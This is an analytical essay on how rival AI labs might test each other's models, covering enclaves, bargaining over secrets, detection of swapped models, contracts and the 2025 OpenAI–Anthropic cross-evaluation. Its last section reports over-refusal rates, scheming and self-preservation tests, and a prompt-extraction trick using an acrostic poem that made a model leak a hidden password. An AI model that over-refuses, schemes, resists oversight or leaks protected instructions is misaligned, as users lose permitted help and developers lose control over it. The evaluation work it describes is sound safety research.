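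The most useful part of an incident report is usually the account of what went wrong, which somebody has to read. A clean team from outside the labs could read the full reports, compare them and write up the causes without naming anyone. Labs could also share some reports directly. Drug companies shared over 10,000 safety studies in a European project called eTRANSAFE, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*. A report on an agent that deleted the wrong files may reveal very little about how the lab trained it, though the lab might still worry about lawsuits and bad publicity.

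Hazardous test questions are a poor subject for joint training, because a model that has learned the questions can no longer be tested with them. A data clean room could work well for the smaller job of checking whether any of Lab B's prompts are in Lab A's training data, which would inflate A's scores. Software could compare the two and report only the number of matches. The labs would have to limit repeated checks, or A could work out B's prompts by adding and removing its own guesses. They might also hesitate to compare their test sets, because A would learn from the overlap how much of B's test it already knew. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that in MELLODDY, even the similarity between two companies' molecules counted as sensitive.

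### Knowledge that does not come as records

The drug companies had an advantage that AI labs mostly lack. They could convert any company's molecules into the same kind of numerical fingerprint, and their experiments produced numbers. Even so, the partners had to follow a detailed manual to make their data compatible. AI labs would first have to agree on what counts as deception, or on when an agent has escaped its limits rather than misunderstood them. Otherwise, two labs could record the same behaviour under different names, and a joint model would treat it as two problems.

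Much of what a lab knows about safety is never recorded. An experienced engineer may notice from the shape of a training curve that a model has started to exploit its reward. A good tester knows when to question a model further after a polite refusal. Federated training could pass on such judgment only if every lab had already labelled thousands of examples in the same way.

A and B could still share it by putting a few people from each lab in the same room. The main protections would then be this clean team's rules and limits on where its members may work next. Those limits would need to last until what the members learned is out of date, but the people who know most about testing are often the ones an AI lab's training team wants back soonest.

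## How valuable a secret can an enclave protect without an owner or a court?

A and B might also want to trade a secret outright. Suppose A has found a way to halve the cost of training and offers to sell it to B. B won't pay until it knows what the method is, but once A has explained it, B can use it without paying.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in selling information. A buyer cannot judge what an idea is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. The problem would disappear if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information. Arrow doubted that the law could ever fully provide them, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff take ideas to new employers. It is also hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones.

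If a buyer instead offers what such secrets have been worth on average, the owners of the best ones won't sell, as Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall*. The average then falls and more sellers leave, until only worthless secrets are on offer.

### Bargaining inside an enclave

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two sides send AI agents to bargain inside a secure enclave. In the paper's model, the seller has a secret worth ω and could earn α₀ω by using it alone, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. The seller decides how much to reveal, and the buyer can either pay for what it sees or take it. Without protection, the buyer has no reason to pay, so the seller reveals nothing and keeps α₀ω, while the buyer gets nothing.

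With an enclave, B gives its agent a maximum budget and A gives its agent the secret. A's agent shows the secret to B's agent, and the two negotiate a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the secret to B and the payment to A together. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything.

The trade creates a gain of ω − α₀ω. Stephenson and colleagues use Nash bargaining, which in this case means that the two sides split the gain equally. The seller gets

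α₀ω + ½(ω − α₀ω) = ((1 + α₀) ÷ 2) × ω,

and the buyer gets the rest. If the secret is worth 100 and α₀ is 0.4, the seller's payoff rises from 40 to 70 and the buyer's from 0 to 30. Their main theorem states that if the agents follow instructions and the enclave is secure enough for the secret, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome.

The gain may be much smaller for a leading AI lab, which can use a better training method itself. If α₀ were 0.95, the seller's payoff would rise from 95 to 97.5 and the buyer's from 0 to 2.5. The model also assumes that the secret is worth at least as much to the buyer as to the seller. Between rivals, it may be worth more to the seller, who loses its lead when the buyer catches up. Then no price would suit both labs, however secure the enclave.

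A could also offer a mathematical proof that the method has some property, without revealing the method. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with such proofs. B may not know which properties to ask about. Something that lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel sounds like a forklift but could be an elephant. The proof also reveals to rivals that such a method is possible. An enclave solves the first problem because B's agent sees the whole secret. It doesn't solve the second, because A also reveals this by offering the method for sale.

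B's agent must also be able to judge what the secret is worth. To check a recipe that supposedly halves training costs, it might have to run training experiments inside the enclave, and those could be expensive.

### Can the agents do the bargaining?

Stephenson and colleagues allow for agents that make random mistakes about the payment. To limit the damage, B's agent cannot exceed its budget, and A's agent refuses any offer below the agreed share. In their example, the seller's share is 0.6 and secrets are worth between 0 and 100. The buyer gains on average as long as errors stay below 60 with a budget, or below 40 without one. With the 0.7 share from the example above, these limits fall to about 36 and 30. Half of all deals also fail because A's agent refuses any underpayment.

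An agent might also misjudge whether it is in an enclave, because it cannot sense where it is running and has only the text and tool results that someone gives it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), funded by the British government research agency ARIA, tested how ten models respond to this kind of evidence. Each model played the seller's agent five times for each combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for a total of 2,000 runs. The buyer's agent asked for the full technical details, and another model scored how much the reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

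| What the seller's agent learned | Average of ten models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 | 0.587 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
| It is in an enclave (no proof) | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 | 0.926 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 | 0.437 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

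After a failed check, all ten models disclosed less than when they had only an unproven claim of an enclave, and less than when they knew there was no enclave. After a passed check, seven models disclosed more than they did with the claim alone, and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can reliably detect danger but not verify safety.

That may be a little harsh. The agents that received a check also received a new tool and an instruction to use it, so they differed in several ways from the agents given only the bare claim. The passed and failed conditions differ only in the tool's answer, and all ten models disclosed more after a pass than after a failure. GPT-4o revealed nothing in more than half of its runs after a pass, but the cause may have been trouble using the tool rather than distrust of the enclave. GPT-5.2's result is more worrying, because it disclosed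 over 40% of the secret after the check had failed.

The experiment used neither a real enclave nor real attestation. Low disclosure could also be a bargaining tactic, since the buyer asked for everything and offered no money. The newest models in the experiment date from early 2026, and later ones may do better. In an earlier trial, though, agents playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had enclave-style confidentiality, the opposite of what Bottazzi and Park expected.

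Labs can largely avoid this problem by having ordinary software, rather than the agent, decide when to release the secret. The software checks the attestation report and withholds the secret until the check passes, much as the labs do in OpenMined's procedure, so the agent never holds the secret in an unverified place.

### The security limit

The theorem applies only if stealing the secret is unprofitable. Stephenson and colleagues treat the companies that provide the enclaves as the possible thieves. To make theft harder, the owner splits the secret into encrypted shares held by different providers, so that any *k* of them can rebuild it but a smaller group learns nothing.

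Let *p*ₖ be the chance that someone detects a conspiracy of *k* providers, and *C* the penalty for each provider if that happens. An undetected conspirator gets an equal share of the secret's value, ω/*k*. The conspiracy does not pay if

(1 − *p*ₖ) × ω/*k* ≤ *p*ₖ × *C*.

Multiplying by *k* and dividing by 1 − *p*ₖ gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

ω ≤ *k* × *p*ₖ × *C* ÷ (1 − *p*ₖ).

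This version comes from the paper's appendix. The derivation in the main text is inconsistent. It starts with a detection chance of *p*ᵏ, which falls as more providers join, but ends with a formula in which the chance rises. In the example below, using *p*ᵏ would give a limit of about $2,800.

The appendix sets the chance of detecting a conspiracy of *k* providers at *p*ₖ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^γ), where *p* is the chance of detecting one provider acting alone. If γ is 1, each conspirator runs a separate risk of discovery. A higher γ means large conspiracies are easier to detect than separate risks alone would make them, for example because somebody talks.

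In the paper's example, three of five providers must collude. Stephenson and colleagues set *p* at 0.005, γ at 2 and *C* at $7.5 billion. The chance of detection is then 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%, and the limit is 0.138 × *C*, or about $1.03 billion. The limit falls quickly under other assumptions, even with *C* fixed.

| Providers who must collude | γ | Chance of detection | Most valuable secret protected |
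|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4.4% | $1.03 billion |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5% | $0.34 billion |
| 2 | 2 | 2.0% | $0.30 billion |
| 1 | Any | 0.5% | $38 million |

The single-provider case is the most relevant to testing an AI model. Splitting a secret works well for storage, but a machine normally has to reassemble the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that machine could take them without help. The OpenMined and AVERI pilots each ran on one company's cloud. Trask and colleagues would probably argue that a theft would still take two conspirators, since they think the cloud host and the chip maker would have to collude. But the cheap physical attacks published in 2025 suggest that the host might not need the chip maker's help.

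### Where the penalty comes from

The $7.5 billion penalty rests on a forecast by Grand View Research, a market research company, that enclave-based cloud services will bring in more than $15 billion a year. Stephenson and colleagues assume a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate, which makes the whole business worth

$15 billion × 0.25 ÷ 0.10 = $37.5 billion,

and divide this equally among five providers. They therefore assume that a provider caught once would lose its entire enclave business for good. If the forecast is twice too high, the limit halves.

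Stephenson and colleagues give no source for the 0.5% chance of detection, and they call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". At 0.5%, protecting a $5 billion secret held by a single provider would require a penalty of about $1 trillion, but if the chance of detection were 40%, the original $7.5 billion would be enough. Labs might therefore gain more from guards, cameras and surprise inspections at the host's data centre than from a heavier penalty. But the right to carry out those inspections would have to come from a contract or from ownership.

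The penalty also depends partly on courts. Stephenson and colleagues include legal sanctions and damage to a provider's other business in the penalty for getting caught. They first present secure hardware as a substitute for legal tools such as non-disclosure agreements, but in their policy advice they describe it as a supplement and suggest combining it with clearer liability for breaches. Their model fits "supplement" better, because a court that awarded large damages would raise *C* and therefore raise the limit.

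Some potential thieves would never pay this penalty. A technician who took a bribe would face dismissal and perhaps prison, but not a loss of $7.5 billion, and an outside hacker has no cloud business to lose. If a host held secrets for many customers and could steal them all in one breach, paying the penalty only once, the limit would apply to their combined value.

Several of the authors had an interest in the technology. Stephenson and Sun worked at Pantera Capital, which invests in blockchain companies, and Miller worked at Teleport and Flashbots, which build products that use enclaves. This is a reason for caution about their broader claims, although a limit of $1 billion would do little to sell the technology to a frontier lab.

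### What frontier models cost and are worth

A model's computing cost gives a rough idea of its value to a thief. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch's data to put the most expensive single runs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI also cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025.

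| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $38 million | Security limit with one provider |
| $141 million | A year of research computing at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese lab |
| $0.34 billion | Security limit with three providers and γ = 1 |
| About $0.5 billion | OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 |
| $1.03 billion | Security limit in the paper's own example |
| $4.1 billion | Anthropic's reported spending on training in 2025 |
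| About $5 billion | OpenAI's research computing in 2024 |

If the weights are worth only what the final run cost, three providers might protect them under the paper's assumptions, but a single provider would fall far short. A's training methods could be worth more than its weights. Denain and Wu point out that most of the money goes on finding out what works, and that a competitor who learned this from a leading lab could get similar results for a fraction of the cost. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research computing other than final runs. Some of that spending produced no useful knowledge, but a thief would avoid that expense too.

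Spending has risen since those estimates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion. These totals presumably include the cost of running models for customers, so they overstate what a thief could save.

A lab's market value gives a much higher figure. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Combs 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Such valuations are very uncertain, since nine days earlier the company had been seeking at most $1.02 trillion (Sorace 2026, *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*). Still, if a leak of the weights reduced the company's value by 1%, its shareholders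 would lose $15 billion, about fifteen times the paper's limit.

A thief would gain much less than that, because it could not openly sell the stolen model, which newer models would overtake within months. The NDAI model uses the same number, ω, for the thief's gain and the owner's loss. But the thief's gain determines whether theft is worthwhile, and A should decide whether to take the risk based on its own loss. A might sensibly refuse to put its weights in an enclave even if no provider had much reason to steal them.

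If B's test set would cost $5 million to replace, it would be worth far less than even the $38 million limit. On these figures, a single enclave could deter the host from stealing a rival's prompts, but not from stealing a frontier model.

### From selling a secret to testing a model

In the NDAI model, a successful deal ends with the buyer holding the secret, whereas in a safety test, A wants B to produce a report without ever receiving the weights. Schlegel and Sun's work on commitments to forget is closer to the safety test. In one example, two countries avoid a war by letting each other's generals inspect their weapons, agreeing on who would win, and then making the generals forget what they saw. Human generals can't forget on command, but a software agent in an enclave could examine A's model, write the agreed report and retain nothing else.

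The NDAI model also differs in treating a secret as divisible. If the secret is worth 100 and the enclave can protect only 50, the seller in the earlier example discloses half. It earns 55, with 35 from the sale and 20 from using the rest itself, while the buyer gets 15. Both still do better than without the enclave. But B can't test half of a model's weights. The nearest equivalent would be for A to submit a less valuable model, as Google did with Flash-Lite, and B would then learn less about the models that matter most.

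The security limit also assumes that every provider values the secret at ω. A host that builds its own frontier models could use A's methods immediately and might be able to hide the theft inside its own research. Such hosts are becoming more common. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which develops frontier models, now rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. But a rival host has large customers to lose, which raises its penalty. If it also owned part of A, it would bear some of A's loss, so shared ownership would help protect the secret even though A and B had no joint company.

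The model also covers a single deal, and Stephenson and colleagues leave repeated dealings and reputation to future research. Partners in safety research would probably test each other's models many times, which gives them another reason to behave. Suppose each yearly test is worth $20 million to B, and B values each year's benefit at 90% of the year before. All the future tests together are then worth

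$20 million × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $180 million.

If A were certain to discover a theft and end the arrangement, B would lose by stealing anything worth less than $180 million to B. If A had only a 50% chance of discovering the theft, the figure would be $90 million. Both figures exceed the single-provider limit but are still well below the cost of a frontier model.

Deleting everything after each test would weaken this protection, because reputation depends on memory. Schlegel and Sun show that forgetting can help when a reputation is used as a threat. In their example, local businesses pay the mafia because they remember what happened to those who refused, and they would all pay less if they forgot together. But A and B need to remember whether the other lab has kept its word, and to compare this year's results with last year's, so they would have to keep the attestation reports, job records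 and results, and delete only the weights and prompts.

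## Which problems between partners do technical controls leave unsolved?

The collaboration could fail even if every control works perfectly. Lab B might never get lab A's weights, A might never see B's prompts, and nothing might leave the enclave without both labs' approval, but B could still send its weakest testers, or the labs could argue over each experiment for so long that A launches the model before they finish.

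*The Two Facets of Collaboration* (Gulati, Wohlgezogen and Zhelyazkov, 2012) separates failures of cooperation, in which partners give less or take more than they agreed, from failures of coordination, in which willing partners cannot fit their work together. Access controls stop a partner from taking too much, but they don't make it contribute, and they often make coordination harder.

### Getting a partner to try hard

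A can use a log to verify that B ran 2,000 prompts on its model, but not that they were B's best. B has a reason to hold some back, because a thorough test helps a competitor improve its product. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* describes a similar problem in a 1986 model by the economist Michael Katz, in which competitors may spend less on joint research because whatever one firm contributes also lowers its rival's costs.

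Publication rights could reverse this incentive. If B is allowed to publish what it finds, revealing a serious fault in A's model could win B some of A's customers, so B would look hard for one. B gains much less from finding a fault if only A sees the results.

A joint venture could employ its own testers and reward those who find faults, though it would have few profits to share with the parents as a further incentive. A contract can at least set a minimum number of staff. Sampson quotes an agreement in which ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq each committed at least five employees to a joint product team. But counting testers is easier than judging their skill. A could check by planting known faults in a copy of the model and seeing how many B finds, although B might find all of those and still miss a subtler one.

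Many rivals avoid the problem by paying a third party to do the research, which leaves them no research effort of their own to hold back. Majewski sorted 128 American research ventures by their contract terms. In 56 of them, the members outsourced most of the research, and nearly all of these ventures split the cost equally. For an average venture, a one-standard-deviation increase in how directly the members competed raised the estimated chance of outsourcing from 47% to nearly 72%. The sample may not be typical, because only 15% of registered ventures had given the authorities their contracts, but the findings suggest that rivals like A and B might prefer a neutral tester to working together.

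Partners can also put in less effort after a good start. IESE Insight's *Preventing free-riding* describes a 40-member machine-tool technology consortium whose members slacked most when they thought it was either very effective or barely effective. B may see little point in testing hard if it believes that A's own safety team catches everything.

### Agreeing on the next experiment

Good testers choose each experiment after seeing the result of the last one, but an enclave runs only programs that both labs have approved, so each new experiment needs another approval. In OpenMined's 2024 pilot, participants spent about 96% of their time reaching agreement, even though the model was public and the test data had only five rows. If each approval took two working days and an investigation needed 15 experiments, the approvals alone would take six weeks.

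*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, an account by a designer at OpenMined, draws on interviews and workshops with AI labs, campaign groups, policy advisers and academics between 2021 and 2023. The designer found that the main friction was organisational rather than computational. Participants had trouble interpreting the security guarantees and were unsure how the agreed rules would apply. One prototype let each party vote on every computation that affected its data, with a chat window for negotiation. Voting makes consent easier to give, but each party still has to give it for every such computation. The account offers no figures, so it is stronger evidence of the problem than of voting as a solution.

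Honest partners have this trouble too. Gulati and colleagues point out that people tend to underestimate how much one task depends on another, and that staff from different organisations may disagree about which uncertainties matter. If B asks for another internal signal, A's engineers might see the request as a minor change or as a new project that needs a fresh security review.

In a joint venture, a manager could approve routine experiments without asking either parent. But Sampson notes that the mechanisms protecting both owners' interests may make the venture slower to adjust. Under a plain contract, each firm usually decides how to do its own part, as when Ramtron and Fujitsu each managed the work at its own site. Dividing decisions this way can be faster, but it doesn't suit an enclave test, because almost any change to B's experiment also changes A's risk.

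A and B could save time by approving types of experiment in advance. B might be free to take any measurement on a standard list, as long as the output stayed below a fixed size. This would probably cover most follow-up questions. A committee with one member from each lab and a neutral chair could decide everything else within a day. Experiments that nobody foresaw would still need the committee's approval, and they may be the most important ones.

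### Losing access after investing

A's power to cut off access protects A from copying, but it also exposes B to what economists call hold-up. Suppose B spends $3 million on tools for testing A's model. The tools would produce results worth $4 million to B with A's model, but only $1 million with any other. Once B has built them, A could charge almost $3 million for continued access, and B would still rather pay than leave. If B expects this, it won't build the tools.

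A could also slow B's requests or end the arrangement, as Anthropic did when it withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025. Moving the model to B's computers would not necessarily prevent this. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration in which the borrower ran a model in an enclave on its own machines, while the owner kept a usage meter and an off-switch that the borrower could not remove.

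If a joint venture owned the testing tools and held a fixed-term licence to the model, A would lose part of its own investment by cutting off access. A contract could set a price and a notice period, and let A suspend access immediately only if it had evidence of misuse. A neutral custodian could hold the decryption key and decide whether A had met that condition. If A broke the contract, however, a court might not award B damages until long after the test would have been useful.

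Gulati and colleagues describe another remedy, an "exchange of hostages", in which both partners make investments that lose their value if the relationship ends. Reciprocal testing works this way because if A cuts off B, B can cut off A, and both lose their tools. The arrangement protects B less if A is far ahead and has little need of B's tests.

Governments can interrupt access too. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, and the company suspended access for every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. A joint venture would probably have been no better protected, since its foreign staff would also have lost access.

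### Checking which model was tested

B also needs to know that the model it tested is the one A sells. A knows which account belongs to B, so it could send B's requests to a more cautious model than the one other customers use. After the launch, B could compare its test results with answers from an ordinary customer account.

That would probably expose a crude swap. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which software told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller versions of one model with about 80%. But the paper's own classifiers scored only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the substitute was a compressed copy of the same model. A statistical comparison also did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy.

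Better methods need the weights of the model that the provider claims to be running. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses those weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. The score for one answer is

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) ÷ √(Σσₜ²),

where *s*ₜ is how surprising the claimed model finds each token (a word or part of one), *H*ₜ is the surprise it would show on average at that point, and σₜ² is the usual variation. Honest providers often run a model with different settings, which tends to shift all the scores together. The method corrects for this by choosing one temperature (a setting that controls randomness) for the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose score is still above 3, because a substitute model tends to produce more of them.

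With 200 requests, the method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often it caught a provider that secretly replaced some of Qwen3.8-27B's answers when the auditors used the provider's default settings.

| Substitute model | 10% of answers replaced | 25% of answers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |
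| Related model with a different design | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller related model | 99% | 100% |
| Another company's model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 100% | 100% |

The second row is closest to the case of A and B. If A wanted to mislead B, it would probably substitute a close variant of the real model, perhaps an earlier version or one with extra safety training. A would also replace all of B's answers rather than a tenth of them, which should make the swap easier to catch.

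*DiFR* (2025) instead has the provider and the checker agree in advance on the random numbers that the model uses to choose its words. This leaves an honest provider very little freedom in what it returns, so a checker can spot deviations by rerunning the model. The method detected heavy compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also requires a party other than A, such as a neutral body or an enclave, to be able to run A's model.

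A service could pass an identity check and change later, so one successful check is not enough. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 services from three unofficial resellers of well-known models failed such a check. Resellers have more reason to cheat than a lab that serves its own model, but the lab's service could also change after passing.

Attestation can provide a continuing check without B ever needing to see the weights. *Attestable Audits* describes a design in which one enclave publishes a signed record that ties the test result to fingerprints of the weights, the test program and the data. A second enclave, which serves customers, starts only if its model's fingerprint matches the one in the record, and it attaches a signed statement to each answer.

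The prototype was very slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip without an enclave. This obstacle may be temporary, because when Cai and colleagues ran a small model on a graphics chip with its own enclave, the protection reduced total output by less than 3% under heavy load. A would also have to serve its customers from enclaves, which is a harder requirement to meet. The fingerprint would have to cover the instructions and filters around the model as well, since A could use them to change the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

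A fingerprint does not show whether a secret model is any good. In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) proposes running an automated audit inside an enclave and tying the verdict to the fingerprint. The demonstration checked Python code for security faults, though the design could also cover model weights. A developer could still run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so B should specify the tests it requires before A runs any.

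A joint venture's board could ask A which model it was selling, but A would still control the servers. An outside auditor with access to A's release process might learn more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two infeasible for now, and they warn that changes to a system can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks. Some of their co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which test models and would benefit from more auditing.

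### Who may use and publish the results

B's staff might invent a way to detect deception while studying A's model, and both labs might claim it. A contract can settle ownership in advance by letting each lab keep its earlier technology and giving each an equal share of anything new. But equal shares do not settle who may license the invention to a third lab. Majewski found a group of ventures in which no member could license joint inventions without every other member's approval. Majewski interprets this veto as a defence against leakage, but notes that it could also let one member hold up the rest.

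Damaging findings are harder to deal with. If B discovers two weeks before the launch that A's model hides its aims, A will want to delay publication. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who give outsiders non-public access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A joint venture might make this worse, because A's directors could block the report if the board needed both owners' consent to publish.

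The labs could instead agree on the rules before anyone knows the result. A might get 30 days to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of trade secrets, after which B could publish. A neutral referee would settle disputes over what counts as a secret. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar chance to correct errors. They also recommend that the public get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators get the full one.

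An enclave could enforce part of this by sending the result to both labs at once and publishing its fingerprint, so that A could not later deny the finding. But someone would still have to judge whether publishing a new way around A's safeguards would warn users or mainly help attackers.

### What researchers remember

B's testers will remember some of what they learn even if no file leaves the enclave. They might notice that A's model plans a long task in an unusual order, or learn from a conversation with A's engineers which experiments failed. Rivals seem to take this risk seriously. Only 19 of the 128 ventures Majewski studied let scientists or engineers move between the members' sites, and ventures between competitors were far less likely to allow it.

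A joint venture can employ the researchers itself and limit when a parent may call them back. B could also promise by contract to keep its testers away from model training for a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. None of this stops an employee from resigning. California, where several leading labs are based, voids most agreements that forbid people to work for a competitor, including those signed by a joint venture's employees.

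The labs could limit what B's staff learn by having AI agents do much of the testing inside the enclave and giving the staff only a summary, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for information too sensitive to share directly. B's testers would have less to take away, but they would also get less practice at recognising a dangerous model.

### How technical controls help in court

Access controls also strengthen a lab's trade secret claims. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets has a similar requirement. If A gave B named accounts, capped B's queries and kept the weights in an enclave, it could cite these measures in court. A would have a much weaker case if it had emailed the weights to B and only asked B to keep them secret.

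Logs make a breach easier to prove. A log can show that one of B's accounts sent 300,000 coding questions during a test that was supposed to cover biological weapons. Suppose B could gain $30 million by misusing its access and would owe $100 million if A proved it in court. If the chance of proof is 10%, B's expected penalty is $10 million, so B would still profit from cheating. If logs raise the chance to 40%, the expected penalty rises to $40 million, which is more than B would gain. Logs and damages are complements in this example, since each dollar of damages deters B four times as much when A has the logs.

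The log is convincing only if neither lab can alter it. If A keeps the only copy, B can claim that A invented the entries. An enclave could sign each entry, or a neutral party could hold a second copy.

Technical controls cannot fill some gaps in the law. The American statute allows reverse engineering and independent discovery, and B might argue that distillation is a form of reverse engineering. A therefore needs a contract that forbids B to train on the answers it receives. A log also records only what B received. To find out whether B's training staff used it, A would need B's internal records, which it might get only through a lawsuit.

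### Could contracts and neutral testers do the rest?

Together, these remedies are a fairly strong argument that A and B don't need a joint company. A contract could set the minimum staff, the notice period and the publication rules. A steering committee could approve new experiments, and a neutral tester could check that A submitted the right model and that B made a serious effort. The labs already have some experience with outside testing. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, describes how its member companies sometimes use outside assessors to confirm safety claims and add independent methods.

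Reputation and the prospect of future work would support the contract. Gulati and colleagues describe research in which firms preferred partners they had worked with before, partly because they knew more about those partners' commitment. But this support depends on both labs expecting the relationship to last. In the earlier example, yearly tests worth $20 million to B had a total future value of $180 million. If the arrangement also had only a 50% chance of surviving each year, that value would fall to about $16 million. In a fast race, one lab may expect to be so far ahead in two years that it no longer needs the other.

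A neutral tester that depends on A's fees may hesitate to publish a bad result, and A could look for a lenient tester. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pool money in a common fund for independent assessments, which would make testers less dependent on any one lab. A neutral tester may also lack B's expertise. Majewski argues that outsourcing saves rivals money but gives them none of the gains from combining what they know. B could share its prompts with the tester, but the tester would probably still lack the judgment of the people who wrote them.

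### Rivals inside a joint company

A joint venture would in principle combine that expertise, but the parents would still compete, and each would have much the same reasons to send weaker staff, hold back its best tests and block an embarrassing report. Oxley and Sampson argue that even a joint venture may not protect direct competitors enough from leakage. Their argument seems to apply to effort and publication as well.

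Joint ventures have a discouraging record. Gulati and colleagues cite studies in which well over half of alliances and joint ventures failed, but that figure combines the two, so it does not show that joint ventures do worse than contracts. Sampson cites 1989 research by Bruce Kogut, which found that joint ventures ended too often for success in meeting their goals to be the only reason.

Members can also lose interest without anybody cheating. The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture* describes a programme run by the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of 19 American companies. The computer maker NCR paid $100,000 to join as a founding member, although it had never researched superconductors. Little more than a year later, NCR and five other original members had left. NCR's officials admitted they had been hasty, so poor planning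 seems a likelier cause than rivalry, but belonging to a common organisation did not keep the members committed.

The most useful feature of a joint venture for A and B would probably be a permanent staff whose careers did not depend on either lab's next model. An independent testing organisation can also provide such a staff, without giving A and B seats on its board.

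## What arrangements have AI labs chosen for testing each other's models?

AI labs have rarely tested each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic completed one round in 2025 and later came close to signing an agreement for another. By September 2026 they were planning a standards body with Google. None of these arrangements involved a jointly owned company, the kind economists recommend for risky exchanges.

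### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

One group of OpenAI's tests checked whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one example, the hidden instructions contained a password and an order never to reveal it. The user asked for a poem whose first letters would spell the password, adding that it was not "mushroom". Opus 4 identified the trick and offered a poem about mushrooms. In another test, it identified a similar attack and chose to return nothing, but revealed the password while explaining that choice.

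The Claude models did as well as OpenAI's best models on these tests, or slightly better. They resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, or deceiving people to pursue a hidden aim.

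Anthropic looked for problems such as flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes some worrying behaviour but no extreme misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests.

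Both labs therefore published some results that favoured their rival and others that embarrassed it. This is mildly reassuring, because a rival tester might understate a partner's faults, or exaggerate them to win customers. But the models were already on sale, so neither lab had to decide whether to delay a launch because of what the other found.

OpenAI seems to have learned a modest amount from Anthropic's tests. The findings mostly matched problems OpenAI was already working on, although it valued the tests in less familiar areas, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so they no longer described its newest model.

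### What the tests could not show

OpenAI warned against exact comparisons, because each lab knew its own models better and had different access to them. For example, OpenAI tested Claude with attacks that people had developed over several messages with OpenAI's own models, and it sent Claude exactly the same messages. Claude resisted them well, which OpenAI had expected because the attacks targeted its own models. Attackers who had spent as long on Claude might have found different weaknesses. The tests also used deliberately difficult situations, so they do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

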